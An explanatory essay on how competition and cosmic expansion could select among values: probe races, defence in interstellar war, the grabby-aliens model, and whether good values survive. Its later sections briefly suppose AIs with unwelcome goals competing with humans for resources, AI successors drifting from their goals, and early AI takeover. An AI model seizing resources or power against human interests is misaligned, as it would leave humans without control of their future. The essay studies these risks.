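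Physical limits on speed would make it pointless for competing sides to burn more energy once both had reached the limit. The thin gas between stars hits a fast probe as a beam of high-energy protons and heats it. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, though a long, thin probe could go faster.

The resources at stake in the first launch are also small compared with those it could reach. Two groups in one solar system can use up at most that system's resources, while the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. Sandberg estimates that the matter in one solar system could send 540 billion tonnes of probes to every star in a supercluster, a group of galaxies with about 10¹⁵ stars, at 96% of light speed.

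Settlers who advance by short hops use up some resources at every stop, but perhaps not much. A colony that leaves a star like the Sun after 200 years, as in the earlier numerical case, has collected at most one fifty-millionth of the light the star gives off over 10 billion years. To use much more, it would have to convert the star's matter into energy quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

Competing by sending more probes could be more wasteful than competing by sending faster ones. If neither side can go any faster and luck decides which probe arrives first, each extra probe raises its sender's chance of winning. In a standard economic model of contests, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two rivals then each spend a quarter of the prize's value, and ten rivals together spend 90% of it. If two groups each owned half of one galaxy and competed in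 this way for another of equal value, each would use up half of what it owned.

Sandberg thinks fast settlement would use only a small share of the resources it reached, but he warns against settling without agreed rules, because groups that are far enough apart can no longer coordinate. He cites an argument that most of the value of resources comes from using them in the very distant future, when a colder universe would allow far more computation from the same energy. By that argument, using resources too early could reduce the computation they allow by a factor of 10³⁰, so a conflict that pushed settlers to use them at once could waste far more than the race to settle.

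### Who can keep what they settle

The Eudaimonians' plan also requires them to hold their systems until the race is over. Shulman argued that they wouldn't need to hold them forever, since a threatened colony could use its resources quickly, even if it had hoped to spread them over trillions of years. Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain from taking settled systems, because the defenders could destroy their resources before an invader seized them. This threat gives no protection against an invader who only wants the defenders gone.

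The most detailed recent case for a defence advantage comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), who imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one controlling the whole Milky Way and the other all of Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. An attacker could focus the light of many stars into a beam that would destroy a planet in microseconds, without warning. But the attacker's information about the target's position would be 5 million years old by the time the beam arrived. The beam could hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that kept changing course.

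Projectiles could steer towards moving targets. But if they travelled at 90% of light speed, the defenders could have over 250,000 years of warning and would only need to push each one slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake for thousands of years in full view. Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually use more resources than it could gain.

To get this advantage, the defenders have to give up living around stars. In Millidge's scenario, they extract the stars' hydrogen and spread out in billions of moving habitats, which wastes energy and slows communication. Dispersal also rules out the largest and fastest minds, which need a lot of computing power in one place. If good lives depend on such minds, the Eudaimonians would have to give up some of what they were racing for to stay safe.

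Millidge thinks defenders have only a small advantage between neighbouring star systems, where an attacker's information is just years or centuries old. Defence is therefore weakest at the scale of Hanson's short hops, where selection can act over the most generations. A newly arrived colony is also an easier target than a prepared one, and Millidge expects short wars in galaxies where two groups of settlers arrive at about the same time.

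Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours infers that, if Millidge is right, whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it, so a settlement phase of a few million years would largely decide who owns what for good. He adds that little would be wasted on war afterwards. But his account relies on Millidge's analysis, so it isn't independent evidence for a defence advantage.

Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* reaches the opposite conclusion about military space operations today. It argues that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking of objects in orbit all favour the attacker. The argument is about the present-day US Space Force, so it doesn't carry over to galaxies. But it does show that defence doesn't always have the advantage in space, and that which side has it depends on distance and technology.

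Carlsmith is surprised how often people tell him they are confident that defence would win in space. Millidge cautions that he is not a physicist, and he leaves out alliances and espionage. Carlsmith adds that if attacking took few resources, everyone else would have to keep building weapons, because locusts like weapons too much to agree to limit them.

One reader of his talk put the chance of a defence advantage at perhaps 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. This assumes that a defence advantage would prevent all loss and that without one everything would be lost. But if locusts won half of all galaxies in the settlement race and a defence advantage let them keep those galaxies, the expected loss would be 60%. If nothing were lost in the race, and locusts destroyed only half the value when defence had no advantage, the expected loss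 would be 10%.

Another comment on the talk raises the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If agents with few resources could trigger it, someone would have to police all of settled space to prevent it, and the distances that protect settlers from invasion would make such policing very hard.

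## Expanding and quiet civilizations across the universe

Shulman's Eudaimonians and Locusts start as neighbours and race for the same galaxies. Civilizations that arise separately may be billions of light-years apart and never meet, but they can end up with very unequal shares of the universe. Suppose a thousand civilizations arise. One expands until it holds 100,000 galaxies of 100 million stars each, and the other 999 stay at their home stars. The expanding civilization then has about 10 billion times as many stars as all the others combined. Even if each of the others filled a whole galaxy, together they would hold only about 1% of the settled galaxies.

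This fits the earlier definition of selection on values, although it involves only one round. It works only if the expanders keep expanding.

### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which spread in every direction at a fixed speed, visibly change the space they take, and stop only when they meet another grabby civilization. No civilization like ours can arise inside their territory. Hanson and colleagues estimate the model's three parameters to within a factor of about four.

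One parameter describes how the chance that a civilization appears rises with time. It depends on the number of *hard steps* in evolution, meaning steps that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. Cancer follows the same pattern, since a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

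On planets that complete the hard steps in time, each step and the period left over at the end have the same average length. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain for complex life. That implies about four hard steps. But life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

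Hanson and colleagues use today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate the rate at which grabby civilizations arise. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about 10 million years, so today's date is like a random draw from the dates when such civilizations begin. The estimate doesn't require humanity to actually become grabby, and they compare it to judging a planet's gravity from how high you could jump, even if you never jump.

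The third parameter, speed, is estimated from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations. If we ignore cosmic expansion, light from a civilization that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at a tenth of light speed reaches us 9 billion years before its settlers do. At 90% of light speed, the gap is only about 110 million years, so few observers would live at the right time to see the civilization before it arrived. Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilizations, if they exist, spread at more than half the speed of light.

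With these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The main evidence for the model is that humanity seems to have arrived early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Most civilizations should therefore appear in the distant future, unless something prevents them. Grabby civilizations would prevent them by filling the universe first, so any civilization that starts in empty space has to start early.

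### How many quiet civilizations there could be

The model shows how many civilizations must stay quiet for each one that becomes grabby before we should expect quiet neighbours, but it doesn't estimate the actual ratio. The figures in the table are based on six hard steps, expansion at close to light speed, and quiet civilizations that last a million years.

| Another quiet civilization | Quiet civilizations per expander needed to expect one | Expected number if the ratio is 1,000 |
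|---|---|---|
| Active at a time and place whose light reaches us now | over 1,000 | under 1 |
| At any time so far in our galaxy | over 10,000 | under 0.1 |
| Active in our galaxy now | over 10 million | under 0.0001 |

If grabby civilizations spread at half the speed of light, the ratios needed are four to eight times lower.

Optimism about humanity's chances of expanding conflicts with optimism about finding quiet neighbours. If humanity is typical and has a one in ten chance of becoming grabby, we should expect only about ten quiet civilizations for each grabby one. Our galaxy would then probably never have had another civilization. Anyone who hopes to find quiet neighbours has to believe that civilizations like ours almost never expand, either because they choose not to or because they die first.

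### Olson's models and a simpler one

The grabby model simplifies earlier work by the physicist S. Jay Olson. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), he modelled expanders as spheres that appear at random and grow, much like bubbles in boiling water. In this kind of model,

share of the universe still unsettled = exp(−X)

where X is the average number of expanders that could have reached a typical place by now. Half the universe is settled when X is 0.69, and 99.9% when X is 6.9. So it takes only ten times as many expanders to turn a half-empty universe into a nearly full one.

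Olson also used the date of humanity's appearance to estimate how often expanding civilizations arise, and the absence of visible ones to estimate how fast they expand. But he modeled when civilizations appear in more detail, instead of using a simple power of time. His framework can include competing expansion strategies and delays between settlers reaching resources and using them.

Olson and Ord, in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), express the rate at which expanding civilizations appear as the rate at which civilizations reach humanity's stage multiplied by the fraction of them that go on to expand. How much of the universe is settled depends only on this product. If civilizations were a thousand times as common but each was a thousandth as likely to expand, just as much of the universe would be settled. A full universe would therefore not show that civilizations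 tend to expand.

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) leaves out the hard steps and models only the rate at which galaxies produce expanders, the speed at which they spread and the earliest date at which they could start. Suppose expanders could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of light speed. Half the universe is then settled today if one galaxy in a million has ever produced an expander. If they spread at close to light speed, one galaxy in a billion is enough.

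### Doubts about the evidence

Kipping's model shows that expanders could dominate even without hard steps, but dropping them removes a reason to think that expanders exist. In 2025, Mills and colleagues proposed that evolution may have had no hard steps, and that our ancestors appeared when they did because Earth's environment only gradually became suitable for them. Kipping thinks such criticism reduces the impact of the grabby model.

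Without hard steps, humanity's early arrival is less puzzling, but it may still need explaining. If small stars keep their planets habitable for trillions of years, nearly all habitable time is still to come. Hanson and colleagues calculate that humanity would then be among the earliest 1% of civilizations, however many hard steps there were, unless small stars were much less likely than large ones to have habitable planets. If such planets are rare around small stars, perhaps because of stellar flares, and there are few hard steps, the puzzle largely disappears. Hanson and colleagues object that this explanation assumes life must develop much as it did on Earth, when it might also develop on ocean worlds.

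The estimates also depend on a *reference class*, the group of observers from which we treat ourselves as randomly drawn. Hanson and colleagues use civilizations that might be about to become grabby. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that we could instead use all observers who exist now, all who could exist, or some narrower group, and that the choice can substantially change our conclusions about life elsewhere. If the class includes people living in settled galaxies, the grabby model can make our position look very unusual, since most observers might live in those galaxies.

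Kipping compares two rules for reasoning from our existence. The *self-sampling assumption* treats us as a random member of a class of observers who actually exist. Even if 99.9% of the universe were settled, a civilization like ours could arise only in the unsettled part, so under this rule our living there reveals little about how much is settled. The *self-indication assumption* gives more weight to possible universes that contain more observers like us. Kipping assumes that civilizations and expanders become common together, so a universe with few expanders has few civilizations of any kind, while a full one has no room for new ones. The self-indication assumption therefore favours a universe between these extremes, with 63% of it settled.

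That figure is close to Hanson and colleagues' 40–50%, but it isn't independent evidence that expanders exist, because Kipping's calculation assumes they can arise. The self-indication assumption also favours quiet civilizations. Hanson and colleagues note that it weights each possible ratio of quiet civilizations to expanders in proportion to the ratio's size. The odds of a ratio of 10,000 relative to a ratio of 10 therefore rise a thousandfold, which makes humanity less likely to become an expander.

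*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without leaving signs we would notice, so an empty sky is only weak evidence that nobody is expanding. It recommends searching for faint signs and for alien artefacts, for example on the Moon. Hanson and colleagues accept that settled regions might look only slightly different from the rest of space. Their model would then still work if we could tell that we were inside a settled region, but we could no longer infer from the empty sky how fast expanders move. If we couldn't tell, we might already live in settled space, and we could not use our date to infer when the deadline falls.

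There may also be no expanding civilizations at all. Olson says in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) that his modelling is consistent with this.

### Selection for restraint

In an older argument, selection favours the opposite values because civilizations that want endless growth don't last. According to Cato Unbound, Carl Sagan believed that species that don't overcome their aggression wipe themselves out. Jill Tarter, a former director of the Center for SETI Research, similarly says it makes no sense to her that a civilization could survive far longer than ours and still be aggressive (quoted in HuffPost's *Cultural Evolution, Extraterrestrials, and Active SETI*).

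Newman and Sagan (1978) argued in *Galactic Civilizations* that a population growing by 2% a year would fill every habitable planet within about 160 light-years in 500 years, even if settlers moved outward at the speed of light. Growth would then have to slow, so any society that avoids overcrowding has to learn to control its population.

They also suggested that advanced societies might abolish ageing. People who could live for millions of years would have more to lose from a dangerous voyage, and selection at home would remove those who cared less about staying alive. Such a civilization could become committed to staying as it is.

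Newman and Sagan calculated that even expanding societies would spread slowly. With a population growing by 0.01% a year and one person in 100 million emigrating each year, the frontier would advance about three millionths of a light-year annually and take about 30 billion years to cross the Milky Way. The frontier in Hanson's earlier numerical case moves nearly 20,000 times as fast, largely because he assumes fast-growing machine colonies.

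The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that limits to growth would select for civilizations that replaced material goals with non-material ones. He thought it unrealistic to transport resources between stars, so he concluded that a civilization could last for millions of years only if its use of matter and energy hardly grew. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, make a related argument based on how cities grow. Energy demand rises faster than population, so a growing civilization needs innovations ever more often to avoid collapse. They conclude that it eventually burns out or gives up growth for stability.

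These arguments rest on assumptions beyond the danger of aggression or growth. Sagan's argument counts against expansion only if whatever cures aggression also removes the wish to expand, since a peaceful civilization might still settle empty space. Newman and Sagan's argument about long lives assumes that people who care less about living long don't have more children. That might be true at home, but settlers on an empty planet could have many more descendants than those who stayed behind. Papagiannis's limit applies to resources that settlers send home, not to those they use where they find them.

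The process that removes expanders would also have to be almost perfect. Suppose every galaxy produces one civilization that wants to expand, and 99.9% of these destroy themselves or change their minds. One galaxy in a thousand would still have one that expands. By Kipping's figures, that is a thousand times as many as it takes to settle half the universe at a tenth of light speed.

The case for expanders requires only a few civilizations to be exceptions, but they must survive long enough to spread beyond the reach of any single war or shortage. Their colonies must then keep expanding for billions of years, perhaps through competition inside the settlement wave, and nobody else must be able to stop them. Newman and Sagan imagined an old civilization that enforced a ban on colonizing inhabited planets, and later suggested that some civilizations might build machines to hunt self-copying probes.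 Kipping cites work by Duncan Forgan that finds galaxy-wide control contrived, given the distances involved, and concludes that hunting machines would generally do little to reduce the number of probes.

Selection for restraint probably can't stop expanders from taking most settled space if civilizations are common. But if only one arises per billion galaxies, even a modest chance of self-destruction could leave large parts of the universe empty.

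### What volume reveals about values

Even if expanders hold nearly all settled space, we know little about what they want. The models define expanders by their behavior, and Hanson and colleagues say that individual motives are "mostly irrelevant" to this kind of selection. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), Olson describes an expander as seeking control of resources as an instrumental goal, which leaves its final values open. The Eudaimonians and the Locusts would both count as expanders. A billion years of expansion doesn't show patience either, because each colony might plan only the next short trip.

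Differences in size among expanding civilizations are even weaker evidence about their values. In the grabby model, the earliest civilizations tend to get the most space, and how early they start depends largely on when life happened to evolve. Expansion speed also matters, but it may depend on technology as much as on values.

The dominant civilizations may also be very unusual. In the opening example, 999 civilizations out of a thousand stayed at home, so most civilizations are quiet even though most settled stars belong to an expander. An expander might not have most of the minds, because it might leave most of its stars unused. But the quiet civilizations together would use more stars only if the expander used fewer than one in 10 billion of its own.

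Expanding civilizations from different origins could have similar values if similar pressures shaped them before they left home. The LessWrong review *the convergent path to the stars* argues that a series of almost winner-takes-all races and other filters limits the values of those who decide how a civilization expands. In that case, most of the selection on values would happen at home, and expansion would mainly spread the values already selected.

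## Whether dominance by such agents destroys or preserves what humans value

An expanding civilization could fill its galaxies with good lives, with paperclips or with nothing but more settlers. The outcome depends on whether agents with good values can compete as well as others and, if they can't, on what the winners would do with the resources.

### Copying the winner's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) supposes that humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with unwelcome goals controls the other 1%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can do whatever the AI does, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep about 99% of total influence.

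The argument needs the *strategy-stealing assumption*, that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy wins and so have no built-in competitive disadvantage. The name comes from a proof about board games, in which the first player could copy any winning strategy the second player had. Agents with good values have to match the AI's *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power they can later use for whatever they decide they want. A patient altruist can save, expand and bargain just as a hoarder does, then build hospitals when the competition is over. But if she starts with 1% of resources, she ends with only about 1%.

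Christiano accepts that an AI could gain a one-time advantage by caring more about the long run than people do. Suppose humans and an AI each hold half of all resources, and the AI saves everything for the distant future while humans save a tenth. Humans then own about 9% of what both sides have saved. Their share needn't fall further after that. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

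Dai also doubts that people can copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An AI that defers to its user will carry out her mistakes too, and rivals can exploit them. Christiano answers that the user should ask the AI to gather flexible influence and leave her in control of it, and let the AI work out how. This seems a fair answer if she can check that the AI has done both, but checking this is a large part of the problem. Christiano also notes that even after some people learn to build AIs that share their goals, others may hand their resources to an AI that merely seemed like a good idea at the time.

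### Whether values and competition will decouple

If every agent could copy every strategy, an agent's growth would no longer depend on its values. Lewontin's third condition would fail, and selection on values would stop. Some writers on AI expect this *decoupling* of values from competition, after which the mix of values at that point could last indefinitely. They argue that a capable agent will notice when acting on its values early would put it at a disadvantage, and will wait. They add that an AI can copy its goals into its successors, and that a mind of any intelligence can in principle have any goal.

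The main reply is that some goals are harder to pass on than others. An agent that keeps redesigning itself has to make sure each new version still has the same goals. Nobody knows how to do this reliably with present AI systems, because their goals aren't stored in a separate file that developers can leave untouched. An agent that aims for powerful successors, whatever their values, can skip this work and try bolder designs.

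Suppose any lineage could grow at 5% a year. A careful altruist lineage gives up one percentage point of growth to check its successors, and none of them ever abandons its goals. A careless altruist lineage skips the checks and loses half a percent of its resources each year to successors that no longer share its goals. Resources under altruist control then grow at 4% a year in the careful lineage and 4.5% in the careless one, so after 500 years the careless lineage has about 12 times as much under altruist control. Both fall behind a lineage that grows at the full 5% because it doesn't care what its successors want.

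Selection doesn't favour complete carelessness among altruists, however. If checking slowed growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, the careful lineage would do better. The most successful altruists would check their successors until further checks slowed growth by more than they reduced the losses from drift. Some drift would remain, and selection could act on the new values it produced.

This would be a problem for a paperclip maximizer too, since it has to keep its successors interested in paperclips. If competition never stops shaping values, a plan to compete now and serve human values later may fail, but an arbitrary fixed goal is also less likely to control the future forever.

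### Races that everyone would prefer to stop

Carlsmith distinguishes whether human values can compete from whether human workers can. A parent who hires a guard for her children uses the guard's labour to serve her own values. In the same way, AIs could do all the work and still serve human aims. Carlsmith thinks human labour will almost certainly become uncompetitive. He also sets aside the technical difficulty of making an AI pursue good aims, and asks whether those aims could lose even after people had solved it.

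They could lose in two different ways, which he thinks people often confuse. In one, competition leaves everybody worse off than under an available alternative. Suppose two civilizations are dividing 100 galaxies. If neither races, each gets 50. If only one races, it reaches 70 but burns 10 on the way, so it ends up with 60 and the other with 30. If both race, each reaches 50, burns 10 and ends up with 40. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet when both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. Arms races can have the same structure.

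The remedy is a binding agreement. Carlsmith is optimistic about many such cases because every party wants an agreement, and he also hopes better technology will make promises easier to enforce.

In the other kind of contest, some values are at a built-in disadvantage, and an agreement may not help. Suppose one of the two civilizations consists of locusts, which gain nothing from a promise to burn less. They might still accept a deal if they care about how many galaxies they consume. If the locusts would consume 50 galaxies in an all-out race and the altruists would keep 40, the altruists could offer them 55 and keep 45 intact, which is better for both. But someone would have to enforce the limit of 55, and locusts that cared only about speed would reject the offer.

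### Which disadvantages compound

Carlsmith lists several ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. How much each matters depends heavily on whether altruists lose resources once or lose a little more every year. In the table, altruists and their rivals start with equal resources, which grow at 5% a year before any losses.

| What the altruists give up | Their share after 100 years | Their share after 500 years |
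|---|---|---|
| One year's growth, once | 49% | 49% |
| A fifth of their resources, once | 44% | 44% |
| 1% of their starting resources, every year | 44% | 44% |
| 0.1% of their current resources, every year | 48% | 38% |
| 1% of their current resources, every year | 27% | 0.7% |

A fixed yearly bill does no more damage than a single loss, because the altruists could set aside a fifth of their starting resources and pay the bill from the 5% return. Caring for vulnerable humans may be like this, since feeding and housing them takes a shrinking fraction of a growing economy if the number of biological humans stays roughly constant. Defending them could be a larger problem. A rival can threaten them repeatedly, and if its arsenal grows with its wealth, spending on defence must grow too.

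Pausing to reflect causes a one-time loss, which is larger the faster everyone else is growing. At 5% a year, a one-year pause makes little difference. If the economy doubles every year, the same pause cuts the altruists' share to a third, and a ten-year pause cuts it to 0.1%. Altruists can keep saving while they decide how to use their savings, so reflection puts them at a disadvantage mainly when they have to settle a question before they act. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent whose strategy causes a lot of suffering. The agent would object to this if it thought about it, but it never does, so it moves faster than an agent that stops to think.

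Moral constraints can hurt or help an agent in long-run competition. Refusing to take part in a profitable coup is a single loss, however large, while refusing to lie or steal may reduce the agent's returns every year. But a reputation for honesty can bring better partners and cheaper loans, so the constraint might even raise returns overall. This is least likely when the agent faces a rival strong enough not to need anyone's trust.

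Some winning strategies might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An altruist who copied them would be creating what she most wants to prevent. People sometimes answer that free societies have outcompeted tyrannies. Carlsmith replies that a century of data on a few political systems is weak evidence about all the systems that advanced technology might allow.

Value drift compounds, as in the example of the careful and careless lineages. A lasting asymmetry in persuasion would compound too. If converting altruists to another view is easier than converting others to altruism, some of the altruists' resources shift to other goals every year.

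In competition with locusts, the loss compounds with distance. It stays tiny for Shulman's Eudaimonians, but it would be large if the locusts could expand 1% faster by burning galaxies.

Carlsmith admits that his test is somewhat unfair, because he can pick whichever imaginary rival has an advantage. It would be very surprising if no possible set of values could beat good ones. But such rivals may never appear, and they may have weaknesses of their own. He also doubts that competitors can be put in a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

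### Consciousness and leisure

Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but removes everything people care about. In the first, people upload themselves, make many copies and gradually hand over parts of their thinking to outside programs that aren't conscious. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, treats this as one of several ways in which competition could change what people are. Each step makes sense by itself, since someone who can cheaply buy arithmetic from a program doesn't need to maintain the skill. If every other mental skill is also cheaper to buy than to maintain, the most competitive uploads end up with no conscious experience. In Bostrom's second future, minds stay conscious, but play, humour and art disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

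Carlsmith compares consciousness to a holiday that a very demanding employer might abolish. He also points out that consciousness may not be optional. If any mind that can model itself and the world well enough is conscious, competition can't remove consciousness without also making minds less capable. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to say whether it is optional.

Losing leisure might matter less than it seems. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, warns readers against judging a digital worker's life by whether they would enjoy constant work themselves. A digital mind's mood would probably be easy to adjust, so the mind could enjoy work that would make a human miserable. But competition would favour whichever mood made the mind most productive. Assadi suggests that such minds might evolve to enjoy their work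 more or to be more afraid of doing it badly.

### Whether hard lives are worth living

Hanson doesn't think hard competition makes life worthless. Nearly everyone who lived before the Industrial Revolution was poor by modern standards, yet most seem to have preferred living to dying. The uploads he describes agree to be copied only if they expect the copy to find its life worth living.

Consent is weaker evidence than it appears. Uploads that would rather not exist leave no copies, so selection favours minds that want to exist, even if their lives are miserable. The argument from history doesn't have quite the same weakness, since we can also look at what poor people enjoyed and suffered. But people in the past had festivals, friends and children, which digital workers might not have.

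The disagreement matters because so many minds could be involved. Suppose the energy that supports one comfortable mind could support 100 at subsistence, and that we simply add up the value of lives. If each subsistence life is worth 5% as much as the comfortable one, together they are worth five times as much. If each is slightly worse than nothing, at −5%, the total is as bad as five comfortable lives are good. A small error about how such minds feel could therefore change whether we judge the whole future to be good or bad.

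Brian Tomasik, an essayist who gives priority to reducing suffering, is much more pessimistic than Hanson. His *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) argues that space settlement would probably multiply suffering, for example by spreading wild animals to other planets or by running simulations whose inhabitants suffer. The suffering could be a by-product of something useful, without anyone wanting it. Tomasik also thinks that suffering probably outweighs happiness in nature, where most animals die soon after birth. Carlsmith suggests that a world of unconstrained competition might resemble nature, which some people see as a mixture of good and bad. If it did, and if Tomasik is right about nature, suffering would probably outweigh happiness in that world too.

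Hanson's frontier has a similar pattern of deaths. In the numerical example, 999 of every 1,000 seeds fail, so the race might create enormous misery if seeds could suffer. But if a seed is a craft the size of a pollen grain, it may feel nothing.

Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) also discusses whether altruists could win first and do good later. Assadi cites it as more sceptical of that plan than Shulman's or Christiano's work.

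### Competition as a source of cooperation

Beren Millidge (2026) argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* that competition produced human values to begin with. This challenges the bleak view, which assumes that competition strips away whatever isn't useful and leaves identical maximizers of power. Even plankton, which compete intensely in fairly uniform water, have not given way to a single superior species. Organisms have limited energy, so they can't be good at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others. The more common a species becomes, the more others also gain by specializing against it.

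Millidge argues that kindness and friendship evolved because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Anger helps by making animals punish cheats, and curiosity helps by making them explore. Many other animals have similar drives, so he thinks AI societies might develop them too, and might even invent something like liberalism so that agents with different aims can work together.

He doesn't expect this in all conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They also need gains to share, ways to communicate, and repeated dealings in which they remember who cheated. The last condition connects cooperation with patience. Suppose two agents gain 3 each when they cooperate and 1 each when both cheat, while one that cheats a cooperator gains 5. If neither ever cooperates again after being cheated, each does better by cooperating as long as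 it values a gain at the next meeting at least half as much as a gain now. For agents that meet every year, even an annual discount rate of 100% is low enough. For agents in distant star systems that deal with each other once a century, the annual rate has to be below about 0.7%.

Selection for patience could therefore support cooperation across space. It would help less at a settlement frontier, where colonies racing in different directions may never meet again.

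AIs may fail to meet other conditions. An AI could become stronger than all the others combined, though Millidge notes that this is much harder than becoming stronger than any one of them. AIs with a single obsessive goal would have less to trade than humans, who want many things. If AIs could read one another's minds, they might cooperate perfectly and have no use for the values that people developed to deal with cheats. Humans follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't calculate when stealing would benefit them. An AI that could always calculate this might cooperate for as long as it benefited, without having anything a philosopher would call a value.

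Readers of *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the LessWrong version of the talk, pressed this last point. One argued that someone who cooperates only out of self-interest isn't a friend and will turn on an ally when circumstances change. Another accepted that machines might develop trust and even affection, but saw no reason why they would extend these to humans or be conscious. He said that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

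These objections seem to refute the claim that competition will preserve what humans value, but not the weaker claim that it can produce some of it. A reply in the same discussion retreats to roughly the weaker claim, saying that competition doesn't always produce goodness but did produce some in human evolution, and that cooperation may be common without involving humans. Another reader pointed to a less encouraging precedent by asking how humans have treated less powerful species.

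Carlsmith raises the same difficulty about the weak. Cooperation gives an agent a reason to be nice to useful partners, but not to those with nothing to offer. At a 2025 workshop, Richard Ngo argued that people should aim for healthy relationships between unequal beings, like that between a parent and a child. His proposal addresses the right problem, but parents care for children partly because evolution favoured parents who did, and AIs would not get the same benefit from looking after humans.

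States already face some of this pressure. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* reports that the political scientist Morgan MacInnes, drawing on work with Allan Dafoe, described how competition can force states to change how they treat their own citizens, in a talk whose title referred to the erosion of welfare. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which states that preserve their citizens' welfare can persist under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. His model shows that welfare erosion isn't inevitable, though a world of two states is a special case.

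The computer scientist David Duvenaud is more pessimistic. In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin, he gave a personal estimate of a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. He thinks this could happen even if every AI faithfully follows its operator, because economic and political competition could still push humans out of power.

### What could end the selection

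Assadi argues that humanity can choose its future only if at least one of three conditions holds.

A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted, because it would have a monopoly on force. Countries might form one voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% with the Industrial Revolution. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country that already produces 15% to about 95%. The government would also have to last, since one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only about a thousandth of the time that Earth is likely to support life.

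Strong coordination among many powers could achieve the same thing without a single ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and moved to the next one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. They enforced the system themselves. States likewise agreed to restrict the gases that damage the ozone layer.

Agreements on a larger scale often fail because the parties can't verify each other's strength or trust each other's promises. Assadi considers several technical remedies, such as large deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, or robots that rivals build together to enforce one. He is cautious about all of them because technology can also help people deceive. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for a fictional disarmament treaty. The software looked honest but would secretly let a country pass off fake warheads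 as real ones. AIs might trust each other more easily if they could inspect each other's code, but a neural network's code may reveal little more about its intentions than a brain scan does about a person's.

A strong advantage for defence over attack would make agreement unnecessary. Foragers in the Andaman Islands could ignore the spread of farming elsewhere until ships could reach them. Groups in space might be similarly secure if defence has the advantage there, which one reader of Carlsmith's talk thought about 80% likely. They might also become secure once the expansion of the universe has carried groups of galaxies out of each other's reach. Altruists would still have to be patient enough to keep competing until they were safe.

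Assadi turns the three conditions into a minimum probability that competition will determine the future:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defence advantage, given neither of these)

If the three probabilities are 50%, 50% and 20%, the result is 5%. This is a minimum because each condition makes choice possible without guaranteeing it. The formula assumes that humanity survives and keeps control long enough for these conditions to matter, so the figure has to be lowered to account for the risk of extinction or an early AI takeover.

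Timing also matters. If competition has already changed what people want by the time one of the conditions holds, they will choose a future that suits their new values.

### The danger of too much control

Stopping selection might require a regime that forbids creating locust-like agents, or that limits space settlement, population growth, new technology and weapons. Carlsmith compares such a regime to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. The regime would have to recognize dangerous values before their holders became powerful, and control competition within its own ranks, since officials who want power for its own sake may rise faster than others.

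Even people who want such a regime may not get the version they have in mind. Carlsmith lists tyranny, incompetence and an end to learning among the possible results. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable, because its rulers would see no evidence of a better way of life elsewhere and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival. Assadi also cites Hanson's worry that a world government would slowly decay without rivals to keep it effective.

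A narrower ban would be less dangerous. One questioner at the talk proposed allowing every set of values except the locusts', and Carlsmith agreed that the problem is easier if only a small range of values has to be kept from power. But another questioner pointed out that the agents people meet will probably be half-locusts, who want growth partly for its own sake and partly for other reasons. A rule against them could cover many companies and governments, and its enforcers would have wide discretion over whom to suppress.

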